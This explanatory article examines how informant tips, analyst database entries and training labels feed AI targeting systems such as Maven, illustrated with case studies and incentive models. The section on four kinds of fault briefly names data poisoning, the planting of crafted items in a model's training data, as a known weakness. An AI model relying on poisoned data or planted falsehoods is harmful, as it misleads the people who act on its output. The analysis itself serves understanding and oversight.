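# Reliability of human reports and labels in military AI targeting

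## How human reports and labels enter AI-assisted targeting

Military targeting means choosing people, buildings and equipment to attack and matching weapons to them. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and suggest targets faster than a human staff could. Much of the data comes from satellites, drones and radar, but much also comes from people. An informant phones in a tip, an analyst enters a building's function in a database, or a contractor labels vehicles in training images as military or civilian. A provider is any person or group whose statement enters the system. Providers make mistakes and repeat outdated information, and some have a stake in what the military does with their statements. How far a commander can rely on a target list therefore depends partly on providers the commander has never met.

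### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend targets or actions, while a person makes the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts it with older software that followed fixed rules. For example, a rule-based program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. An AI system instead derives statistical patterns from large amounts of data, so every answer depends partly on how people collected and labelled that data.

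*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. If such a weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Human review is a real safeguard only if the person has some way to find out that the output is wrong. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, weakens this safeguard further.

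The boundary can also shift within one piece of equipment. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which fires by itself in automatic mode but leaves that decision to its operator in manual mode. Diplomats have mostly argued about autonomous weapons. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on them, and the UN's description of an autonomous weapon does not cover software that nominates a target and leaves the attack to someone else.

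### From intelligence to strike

Military doctrines divide targeting into phases, and the divisions vary. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four:

1. Commanders set the objectives.
2. Staff identify targets, build target lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces find the target and attack it.
4. Staff assess what the attack achieved.

In practice the phases overlap and repeat. Blanchard and Bruun think that using AI to set objectives is still mostly an aspiration. They place its present and near-future uses in the other phases, where it can nominate, prioritise and track targets and help assess damage.

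Two checks between the proposal of a target and the attack matter most for human reports. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Target validation checks whether striking a vetted target serves the objective and is lawful. If a report places a weapons store in a farmhouse, the people who vet the target have to establish whether the weapons are there, and the people who validate it have to decide whether destroying them would help the campaign and be legal. Validation relies on the result of vetting, so even sound legal reasoning can rest on a false report that vetting failed to catch.

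### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Military Times, it combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) puts the number of additional feeds at more than 150. The system then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages, which are detailed attack plans.

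Much of the data Maven takes in is text. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays reporting by Defense News, lists intelligence reports among Maven's sources and gives the Pentagon's figure of about 6 million pages of text a day. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual procedure for submitting situation reports with a Maven application, so a marine's account of events can now go straight into the platform.

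More than 20,000 military personnel used the Maven Smart System in May 2025, and by September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, the department's AI chief says that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. This consolidation appeals to staff who used to search several databases, but it could also put one wrong entry in front of many more people.

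People still decide what to strike, but they have little time to do it. American officials told Defense News that Maven helped identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

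The several kinds of AI in a platform like this handle human statements differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. It also distinguishes vision models, which recognise objects such as tanks in images, from large language models, which vendors offer for drafting briefings and reports. A language model may summarise an informant's tip because the tip is text, while a label on a training photograph affects how a vision model recognises objects. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures predate the Iran war by at least a year, and the current version may be more or less accurate.

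At the start of the Iran war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Accounts of what Claude did conflict. Military Times reports that Claude itself ranked targets by strategic importance semi-autonomously and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post and the Guardian attribute the suggested targets, coordinates, priorities and legal evaluation to the wider system, of which Claude was one component. NDTV calls Claude Maven's "brain". The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was used for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", but a columnist in The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) objected that nobody had disclosed what those phrases meant in practice.

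Sources disagree about when Claude's use in Maven began. NDTV dates it to November 2025, while Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says the Pentagon was integrating Claude from late 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The accounts agree that Claude worked inside a system that nominated and ranked targets, but whether Claude did the ranking is unconfirmed. This matters for human reports because a model that only summarises a tip can drop a qualification from it, while one that ranks targets also affects how much the tip counts.

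The Pentagon has since taken Claude out of Maven. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted the software available for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He mentioned Maven users who had worked with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

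The legal dispute over the designation has continued after the migration. A federal court in California invalidated one basis for the designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). In November the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Neither the litigation nor the change of model corrects a bad tip or an old database entry. But a new model may summarise the same report differently, so a test of how faithfully Claude handled reports would provide little evidence about how its successors handle them.

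### Five places where people's statements enter

An informant's report is a statement by a paid agent, a prisoner or a member of the public about a particular person, place or event. Someone else usually writes it down. It enters the targeting process while staff are identifying targets. A false report sends their attention to the wrong place and can also distort how people interpret what they see there. A drone crew that expects a weapons store will look at a farmyard differently from a crew that expects a farm.

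An intelligence analyst's database entry records what a building or site is and where it stands. The analyst may write it years before any operation, and by the time planners retrieve it to build target lists, it looks like a settled fact. A wrong entry misleads everyone who retrieves it, including people who don't know who wrote it or why, until somebody corrects it.

Training labels enter earlier, before the system goes into use. A soldier, analyst or contractor assigns a category such as "fighter" or "military building" to each item of data, and developers adjust the model until its outputs match those categories. Journalists have described Lavender, an Israeli system, as using this kind of learning to classify people. One wrong label in a large set may have little effect, but a consistent labeling mistake shifts the model's output for every similar item, and the cause is not visible in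 any single target file.

A model trained on correct labels can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who told Defense One that the system "was confidently wrong", blamed the training data.

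A partner force, meaning an allied army or militia, may request a strike on a position while a mission is already under way. If the partner's troops are under fire, there may be little time to vet the request, and the force with the aircraft may have nobody close enough to check the position. An error in the request can lead to an attack within minutes. The request can also rest on a tip that the force with the aircraft already has, so a single tip can appear to have two sources.

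In a post-strike assessment, the strike unit or analysts reviewing video and imagery judge what an attack hit and whom it killed. The assessment belongs to the last phase of the targeting cycle, but it also affects the next round. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses past performance against similar targets when it recommends a weapon, and the record of that performance depends on the accuracy of earlier assessments. If assessors record dead civilians as fighters, the informant who named them will also look accurate.

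Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without those checks, he argued, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that the US Central Command team that does this work, assessing civilian casualties, went from ten people to one in early 2026.

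### Four ways a statement can be wrong

Any of these statements can be false for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another. The table shows four ways the same false report, that a farmhouse contains rifles, could arise.

| Fault | What happened | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The witness mistook farm tools for rifles. | A fresh look by someone who has not heard the report | Searching for a motive |
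| Staleness | The rifles were there in spring and have since gone. | A date on the sighting, and a recent observation | Establishing that the witness is honest |
| Bias from a stake | The army pays for each tip, so the witness reports every doubtful box. | Finding out about the payment, and asking people who do not share the stake | Collecting more tips on the same terms |
| Deliberate deception | The witness knows that the house is empty and wants it destroyed. | Checks that the witness cannot foresee | Confirming only the details that the witness chose to give |

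Staleness differs from the other faults because the statement was true when someone made it. The witness may have an excellent record, so a grade for past accuracy would not reveal the problem. Press reports blame staleness for the Minab school strike. Deception differs because the deceiver can adapt to the checks. It can also affect training data through data poisoning, the deliberate placing of false or crafted items in the data from which a model learns. Blanchard and Bruun count data poisoning among the known weaknesses of military AI.

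In real cases, these faults overlap. A man with a grudge may sincerely believe the worst of his neighbour, in which case his report combines honest error with bias. Lewis said that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". This is one practitioner's judgement and doesn't measure how often each fault occurs, but it is a reason not to focus only on catching liars.

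### One tip, from phone call to target list

The following case and its numbers are invented, and the software in it is generic. Nothing below describes Maven's internal workings. Wood and colleagues concede that discussing some military systems takes "educated guesswork" because so much of their design is secret.

A man phones an army tip line and says his cousin saw men carrying long boxes into the farmhouse by the bridge, perhaps two weeks ago, and that the boxes might have held rifles. He does not mention that he and the farmer are in court over a field. A careful listener might put the chance that the cousin saw this at 70%. If he did, the chance that the boxes held weapons might be 40%, and if they did, the chance that the weapons are still there might be 50%. Multiplying these estimates (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5) gives about a 14% chance that the caller's story is true and still current.

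The call-taker's form has one box for a date, and she enters the date of the call rather than the date of the sighting. The sighting then looks recent to anyone who reads the form. Because the form doesn't record the doubt about whether the weapons are still there, the implied chance that they are doubles to 28%.

An analyst then opens a database entry for the farmhouse. The menu of building types includes "weapons store" but not "possible weapons store", so he picks "weapons store" and puts his reservation in the remarks. He also grades the report F6 on the Admiralty code, NATO's scale for sources and information, meaning he cannot judge the caller's reliability or the truth of the story. The grade stays with the original report, and the new entry has no field for it. A reader who sees only the building type does not see the doubt about the boxes, which brings the implied chance to 70%.

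Overnight, a language model condenses several hundred reports for the morning briefing. Its line on the farmhouse reads, "Local source reports weapons store near bridge." This leaves out the cousin, so a second-hand story now looks like an eyewitness account. The line also doesn't indicate any uncertainty, although nobody has learned anything new about the farmhouse since the phone call.

Meanwhile the cousin has told the same story to a partner militia, whose commander asks for a strike. The software counts his request as a second source. This is circular reporting, in which a single statement arrives by two routes and looks like confirmation. A drone passes over, and the vision model marks a covered pickup in the yard as a military truck, because the people who labelled its training images had put covered pickups in that category. The farmhouse now has three apparent indications against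 it and ranks ninth on a list of 200.

The officer who vets the list sees coordinates, a building type, a rank and the words "three sources". The doubts remain in the remarks field, the grade on the original report and the recording of the call, where an officer with twenty minutes to spare could find most of them, but the court case appears in none of these places. If the officer approves the entry and the strike goes ahead, an assessor working from video will see a ruined building and may copy its type from the database, recording it as a destroyed weapons store. The caller is then credited with an accurate report, and his next tip will get a better grade.

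## Identifying a provider's stake in the outcome

A provider's stake is what they gain or lose depending on what the military does with their statement. In the farmhouse case, nobody asked the caller how he got on with the farmer, so the file didn't mention the lawsuit over the field. The person who takes a report should ask about stakes before anyone grades it, because the reliability grade is supposed to take motive into account and the provider may be impossible to reach later.

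### Four questions to ask first

A provider has a stake in the outcome if he or someone connected to him, such as a brother or commander, would gain from a strike on the named person. The gain may be land, a government post, a cancelled debt or the end of a feud. The call-taker could have asked the caller how he knew the farmer and whether their families had quarrelled over land or money. Because a caller with a stake may hide it, someone should also ask a neighbour or check court records.

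A provider's stake depends partly on who pays them and for what. A fee per tip encourages weak tips, and a monthly wage gives an informant a reason to produce something every month. A contractor who earns a fee per labelled image gains by working fast, even if the labels are wrong. Strike units can have a similar stake, as in Ukraine, where drone units earn points for confirmed strikes.

A provider's stake may lie in what he expects to happen if he says nothing. A prisoner, for example, may believe that he will stay in his cell until he names somebody. He may have no quarrel with the man he names, so a search for a grudge would find nothing. Interviewers should therefore record any threats and promises made before the statement.

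Identifying a provider's stake includes finding out who else the provider serves. A partner force answers to its own government or clan as well as to its ally. An interpreter may come from one side of a local dispute. An informant may sell the same story to two agencies, which is another way for circular reporting to start.

### Why differing interests make messages less informative

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. The sender faces no direct penalty for lying, and the receiver cannot check the message. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

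In an invented example, an informant knows how dangerous a man is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the army considers every value equally likely. The army wants its response to match the danger. The informant dislikes the man and wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the danger warrants. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

If the army believed exact figures, the informant would add 0.1 to every one. The army would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and the figures would become uninformative. But he can still credibly send two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The army responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the man's danger is exactly 0.3, the informant wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no preference. He prefers the first message if the danger is lower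 and the second if it is higher, so he reports the range truthfully.

The informant could credibly distinguish five ranges with a bias of only 0.02, but none with a bias of 0.25 or more, in which case the army should ignore him. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better on average as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and shows that the theorem still holds.

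In the example, "above 0.3" covers 70% of the scale, so this informant's warnings are vaguer than his reassurances. By the same reasoning, praise for the farmer from the man suing him would deserve more attention than an accusation.

The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias. An army that doesn't know about the lawsuit cannot correct for it properly. Real informants also differ from the model because lying can be difficult or risky for them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which a sender can say anything without penalty with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An army can bring an informant closer to the second case by asking for things that are hard to invent, such as a dated photograph of the boxes, though he can still leave things out.

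### Private quarrels in wartime denunciation

In a civil war, people can use an armed group to act on their private grievances. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, treats the killing of selected individuals as the joint work of an armed group and the civilians who inform for it. In a war without front lines, an army often cannot tell who is helping the enemy, but the neighbours may know. The army wants to deter people from helping the enemy, but a neighbour may inform to gain a field or take revenge.

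Kalyvas calls this kind of informing "denunciation" and considers it central to all civil wars. In *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* he argues that violence often grows out of local and private conflicts that have little to do with the division the war is officially fought over. Guy Lancaster, reviewing the book, quotes its phrase for how these conflicts and the wider war meet, "the convergence between local motives and supralocal imperatives".

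An informant with a grudge usually knows his enemy well. He can correctly describe the house, the car and the daily routine, and these details will pass a check even if the accusation is false. But a grudge does not prove the accusation false, since people also quarrel with real fighters.

Lancaster adds that Kalyvas rejects the assumption that the most contested areas suffer the most violence. Kalyvas argues that few people dare to inform where neither side can protect them. A rush of tips after an army takes control of a district may therefore mean only that informing has become safer, for liars as well as for honest witnesses. His theory explains when people denounce one another, but it does not give a rate of false accusations that an army could use elsewhere.

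### Cases from before AI targeting

The following cases date from 2001 to 2016. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven Smart System, began in 2017, so the cases are evidence about human reports, not about AI.

#### Yemen, 2010

In late May 2010 an American strike in Yemen's Marib province killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, describes him as a leading mediator between the government and al-Qaeda's local branch. Several outlets reported that he was on his way to ask its members to surrender. The Yemeni government had reportedly supplied intelligence for the strike.

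In 2011 the Wall Street Journal reported that some American officials suspected a trick. Al-Shabwani's relations with the family of President Ali Abdullah Saleh had soured, according to Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike*, and one official told the Journal, "We think we got played." Other officials did not believe there had been a plot. Current and former military officials said the Yemenis did not mention that al-Shabwani would be present, according to a passage of the Journal's story reproduced on the blog emptywheel.

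Yemeni officials denied knowing that al-Shabwani would be at the meeting. His father replied that the government knew "because they sent him there", as Newser reported. Another American official, quoted by Airwars, blamed his own side, saying that US special operations command had not really known who attended such meetings. The strike also cost the Yemeni government billions of dollars in oil revenue, because al-Shabwani's tribe attacked a pipeline. That loss counts slightly against a calculated plot, although a plotter might not have foreseen it.

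The statements in the intelligence may have been accurate, since several outlets placed al-Qaeda members at the scene. If so, checking each one would not have revealed that a name was missing. Vetters also have to ask who else will be there. The Americans had few ways to find out in Yemen, because they lacked an extensive network of informants and relied on Yemeni intelligence, according to the encyclopaedia article *2010 Wadi Abidah airstrike*.

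#### Galkayo, Somalia, 2016

On 28 September 2016, fighters near the town of Galkayo attacked a patrol from Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia. American forces working with the patrol carried out an air strike. The next day, U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. self-defense strikes in Somalia* (2016) called the attackers al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the command was fighting in Somalia.

In an official assessment published that November, U.S. Africa Command (2016) found that the strike had killed ten members of a local militia, not al-Shabaab, and wounded three. It concluded that no civilians had died and that the strike was lawful self-defence because the fighters, whatever their affiliation, had attacked the patrol. The command said that the Puntland forces had requested the strike and that American forces had also relied on their own assessment of the situation.

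The militia belonged to Galmudug, a rival region neighbouring Puntland. The EastAfrican's *Somalia* (2016) reports that Galmudug officials said Puntland had deliberately misled the Americans, and that they put their losses at 13 dead and seven wounded. Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab* (2016) presents the strike as an example of the danger of working with feuding armed factions.

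Puntland had a clear stake in the outcome, but there is little evidence of deceit. The official assessment established who died but did not determine whether anyone lied. According to a Washington Post investigation that Airwars cites, Puntland had sent the patrol to look into a "suspicious group", and the suspicion that al-Shabaab was involved came from American surveillance imagery. If that is right, the original mistake may have been American, and Puntland may have believed it or seen no reason to correct it.

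#### Azizabad, Afghanistan, 2008

Coalition and Afghan troops raided the village of Azizabad on 22 August 2008, with an American gunship firing in support. An early American inquiry put the number of civilian deaths at six. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US Central Command later raised the figure to 33, including at least 12 children, and counted 22 insurgents among the dead. The command maintained that the troops had acted on credible intelligence.

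An Afghan court disagreed and sentenced a leader from a rival village to death for giving false information that led to the deaths of 91 innocent people, HeraldNet's *Feud, falsehoods inspired U.S. Afghan attack* reported. An Afghan member of parliament who had investigated the raid said that every man killed worked for a private security company at the coalition's base, according to an Associated Press report on Fox News (2015). USA Today's later investigation, which RallyPoint reposted, describes spying and tribal infighting among warlords whom American units had helped bring to power.

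Of these cases, the verdict comes closest to an official finding that someone with a stake in the outcome gave a false tip. But it came from the courts of a government that was openly quarrelling with Washington over the deaths. Human Rights Watch (2009) did further research on the raid and said that weaknesses in the American investigation called into question the Pentagon's commitment to avoiding civilian casualties.

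People reporting deaths also had a stake in what they reported. Asia-Plus (2008) pointed out that both governments paid condolence money to victims' relatives, which gave people a reason to invent deaths. The payments could have inflated the death toll, but they have no bearing on whether the original tip was true.

#### Bounties and Guantánamo

After the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, American leaflets promised rewards for help in catching members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. One offered "wealth and power beyond your dreams", and another reward was worth about $4,285. Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues (2006), at Seton Hall University's law school, studied who had handed over the prisoners the United States sent to Guantánamo Bay. Their *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* analysed 517 summaries of evidence that the US government had written about the detainees.

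The study's best-known figures are that American forces captured only 5% of the detainees, while Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan partner force, handed over 86%. The 5% is a share of all 517 summaries, but the 86% is a share of the 56% that identify a captor or place of capture.

| Captor | Share of all summaries | Share of those that identify a captor or place |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani authorities, or capture in Pakistan | 36% | 66% |
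| Northern Alliance or Afghan authorities | 11% | 20% |
| United States | 5% | 8% |
| Other coalition forces | 2% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |
| Not stated | 44% | – |

Based on the summaries alone, the share from Pakistan and the Northern Alliance is 47%. Denbeaux and colleagues infer that third parties probably captured the rest, because the government would know which prisoners its own forces had caught. That inference is plausible, but the summaries don't document it.

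The figures also do not show how many captors received a bounty or how many lied. The clearest evidence of false accusation concerns the Uighurs, Chinese Muslims who had fled persecution. Bounty hunters handed them over, and the government later conceded that many were not enemy combatants. The study's two lead authors represented two detainees, so they had a stake too. That is a reason to check their reading of the documents, which anyone can do against the government's own summaries.

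### The search for a case involving AI

A limited search found no published case in which a tip from someone with a stake in the outcome passed through an AI system and led to a strike. Several recent incidents come close in some respects.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report reached units across the US military during the war with Iran, and the military began planning a response. The article links the false report to the use of AI but does not establish that an informant with a stake in the outcome was behind it. The problems that The Decoder reported in the Minab school strike, an unseen note and poorly connected systems, were failures of record-keeping.

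A raid in Syria in October 2025 better fits the pattern of a tip from a source with a stake in the outcome. American forces reportedly killed Khaled al-Masoud, an undercover agent for the Syrian government, instead of an Islamic State official. His family blames faulty intelligence from the Syrian Free Army, a local force that did not respond to questions, according to Defense News' *US raid allegedly killed undercover agent instead of IS official*. An analyst in the same Associated Press report, also published by iNFOnews.ca as *US raid allegedly killed Syrian undercover agent*, says feuding groups have sometimes used the coalition to settle scores. It is unclear whether anyone lied, and no public evidence shows that AI helped choose the target.

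Airwars records a more recent disputed strike in Somalia, from September 2025. US Africa Command said it had targeted an al-Shabaab weapons dealer, but local officials and relatives said the dead man was a clan elder. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the accusation. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but casualty trends cannot show whether a tip from someone with a stake in the outcome led to a particular strike.

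The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened. After a strike at al-Qaim in Iraq killed a student in February 2024, the US military could not say whether it was one of 85 strikes that used AI, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that the military could not trace where the intelligence had come from. A spokesperson has said that an internal investigation found no indication of AI in that strike. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, says that the assessments have not covered the technology used to select targets. If a tip from a provider with a stake in the outcome had passed through software, it would be hard to find in such files.

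### Paying for true information

An army might try to outweigh a provider's stake by rewarding accuracy, paying only when information leads to a result such as a capture, a strike or a find of weapons. This discourages idle tips, but much depends on which result is rewarded. Paying for captures rewards anyone who can deliver a prisoner, and paying for strikes rewards anyone with a convincing story. Paying for weapons finds is safer, although an informant can plant the weapons himself. An honest witness who is only 30% sure of something important may also decide that reporting it is not worth the trouble.

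The threat of losing future income deters an informant from lying only if he thinks he is likely enough to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a false tip pays 100 and an informant whom the army exposes as a liar loses 300 in future income. If the chance of detection is *p*, lying brings him 100 − 300*p* on average. That is more than zero whenever *p* is below one third, so an informant who cares only about money will lie unless he expects the army to catch at least one false tip in three.

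Now suppose soldiers withhold 50 of the informant's wages if he has nothing to report. He then gains more by lying than by staying silent as long as the detection rate is below one half. An informant who is about to leave the country has no future income to lose, so the 300 does not deter him.

A private gain changes the informant's expected payoff much more. If the tip gets a rival killed and that death is worth 500 to the informant, lying brings him 600 − 300*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. He still gains 300 when detection is certain, so no detection rate deters him.

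This calculation assumes that the army discovers the lie after the strike. If the army catches it beforehand and withholds the fee, the informant gets neither the money nor the death he wanted. His average return becomes 600(1 − *p*) − 300*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds two thirds. A check before the strike can therefore deter a liar who expects it, even if later audits would not deter him.

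#### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person earns the most, on average, by stating the probability he believes. The best-known basis for such a rule is the Brier score. Using it, the army could pay 100 × (1 − *d*²), where *d* is the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the weapons are there and 0 if they are not.

Under the formula, an informant who believes there is a 60% chance of weapons expects a fee of 76 if he reports 60%, 67 if he exaggerates to 90%, and 60 if he claims certainty. He can also report a doubt without losing the whole fee, which he cannot do under simple payment by result.

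The formula fails when an informant has a large outside stake. An informant who knows that the house is empty earns 100 for saying 0% and 19 for saying 90%. If saying 90% brings a strike worth 500 to him, he gives up 81 to gain 500. The army also has to learn the truth to pay him, and it may never inspect the houses it does not strike. Finally, an informant could make a living by reporting that empty barns are empty, because the formula pays well for any safe and correct statement.

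#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays each provider according to how well his report predicts another provider's report on the same thing, so it can be used when the truth is unknown. Paying providers simply for agreeing would not work, because it would encourage them to give the usual answer. Suppose that 5% of farmhouses hold weapons and that each witness is right 80% of the time. A witness who thinks he saw weapons should still expect a second witness to say "empty" about 70% of the time, so he would earn more by saying "empty" himself.

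Peer prediction corrects for this. The army calculates that the second witness has a 30% chance of reporting weapons if the first saw them, and a 21% chance if he did not. It converts the first witness's report into the matching forecast and uses a scoring rule to compare that forecast with the second witness's answer. If the second witness is honest, the first earns most by being honest too.

With payments on a scale of 100, a witness in this example who lies about what he saw loses less than 1 on average, so even a mild dislike of the farmer would outweigh the incentive to tell the truth. The method also assumes that witnesses see things independently and do not coordinate. Two cousins who want the same field can agree on a story and be paid because their reports match. Two honest people who heard the same rumour can be paid for the same reason.

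Peer prediction is better suited to image labelling than to informing, because many labellers can work on the same picture without knowing one another, and few of them gain from a particular answer. But labellers who share a mistaken idea of what a military truck looks like will agree with one another and earn full pay.

### Interested sources with good access

Rejecting every provider with a stake would exclude many of the people who know most, and witnesses with no connection to anyone involved often have nothing to report. Someone who can say where a commander sleeps is likely to be his relative, subordinate or rival. A partner force may have the only troops near a village, and a prisoner may be the only person who has seen the inside of a building.

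When a provider has a stake in the outcome, an army should give the report less weight and check it. How much less depends on how often people with that kind of stake name the wrong person. The army can estimate that only if it records stakes and later outcomes, including those for tips it did not act on.

Checks should focus on the part of the statement that serves the provider's interest. A rival's description of the farmer's house needs little checking, because he has no reason to get it wrong. His claim about the boxes should be checked against a source that has no part in the quarrel and has not heard his story. The cousin is a weak check because he belongs to the same family and may want the field to stay in it. An older drone recording of the yard, or a neighbour on good terms with both men, would be more useful than another call from the family.

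## Grading the source and the report

NATO members use the Admiralty code to tell later readers how far they can trust a source and his report. The code pairs a letter from A to F with a number from 1 to 6. The letter grades source reliability, based on the source's record, access and motive. The number grades information credibility, which is how likely the report is to be true given its content and its fit with other evidence. B2, for example, means a usually reliable source and a probably true report.

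### The letters and the numbers

Official definitions differ slightly. The table compares a 2003 NATO standard with the US Army's human intelligence manual, FM 2-22.3. It takes the NATO wording from a quotation in Dragos and the Army wording from the encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*. NATO's later doctrine, AJP-2.1, keeps the same two six-point scales.

| Letter | Label | NATO standard | US Army manual |
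|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source | No doubts, and a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Past success, but some doubt in a particular case | Minor doubts, and a mostly valid record |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, and some confidence | Doubts, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not | Significant doubts, but some valid information in the past |
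| E | Unreliable | Past use showed that the source deserves no confidence | Not authentic, trustworthy or competent, with a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use | Too little information to judge |

The differences between the NATO and American wordings can change a source's grade. Suppose an informant has given two tips and both were right. He fits C under the NATO wording because the army has used him only occasionally, but he could get a B under the American wording for a mostly valid record.

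The numbers follow the American manual's criteria here:

| Number | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm the report, which is logical and fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | The report is logical and fits, but nobody has confirmed it |
| 3 | Possibly true | The report is reasonably logical and agrees with some other information |
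| 4 | Doubtful | The report is possible but not logical, and there is no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | The report is not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is no basis for a judgement |

A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation. In the farmhouse case, the militia's request for a strike would not justify a 1, because the militia and the caller both got the story from the same cousin.

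F and 6 mean that nobody has judged the source or report, not that it is worse than one graded E or 5. A first-time caller gets an F because he has no record, and he may be more truthful than a source with a D. A programmer can easily miss this distinction. The repository *Admiralty Scale* supplies the grades as tags that a program can store, and simply converting the letters A to F into the numbers 1 to 6 would rank every unknown caller below sources known to be unreliable.

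Graders judge the source and the report separately because good sources make mistakes and bad ones sometimes tell the truth. In Wikipedia's *Admiralty code*, the rule is to consider each grade in isolation from the other. For example, a trusted informant's story should get A5 if drone footage contradicts it, while a known liar's report of a collapsed bridge should get E1 if two patrols have also seen the damage.

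The first grade usually comes from someone close to the source, such as the soldier who handles the informant or the analyst who receives the report. The reader is often a different analyst, who may know nothing about the source except its letter grade.

### Three reports with the same missing field

In these invented examples, an analyst grades three reports on the same morning.

A shopkeeper has given the army twelve reports in two years, and ten were correct. She now says that armed men slept in the disused mill last night. Nobody else saw them, but patrols have met fighters on the road by the mill all month. Her record earns her a B, and this report earns a 2.

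A man who has never called before says that a bomb-maker lives in the white house by the quarry. Yesterday's drone images show a house with no roof and grass growing inside. The analyst grades the report F5 because she cannot judge the caller's reliability (F) and the images make his claim improbable (5).

The third report comes from a deputy police chief who attends the district's security meetings. He has also given twelve reports, of which eleven were correct. He says the head of the water board is paying the fighters, which fits what the analyst knows about their money. He also wants the water board job for his brother. His record and the report's fit make this another B2.

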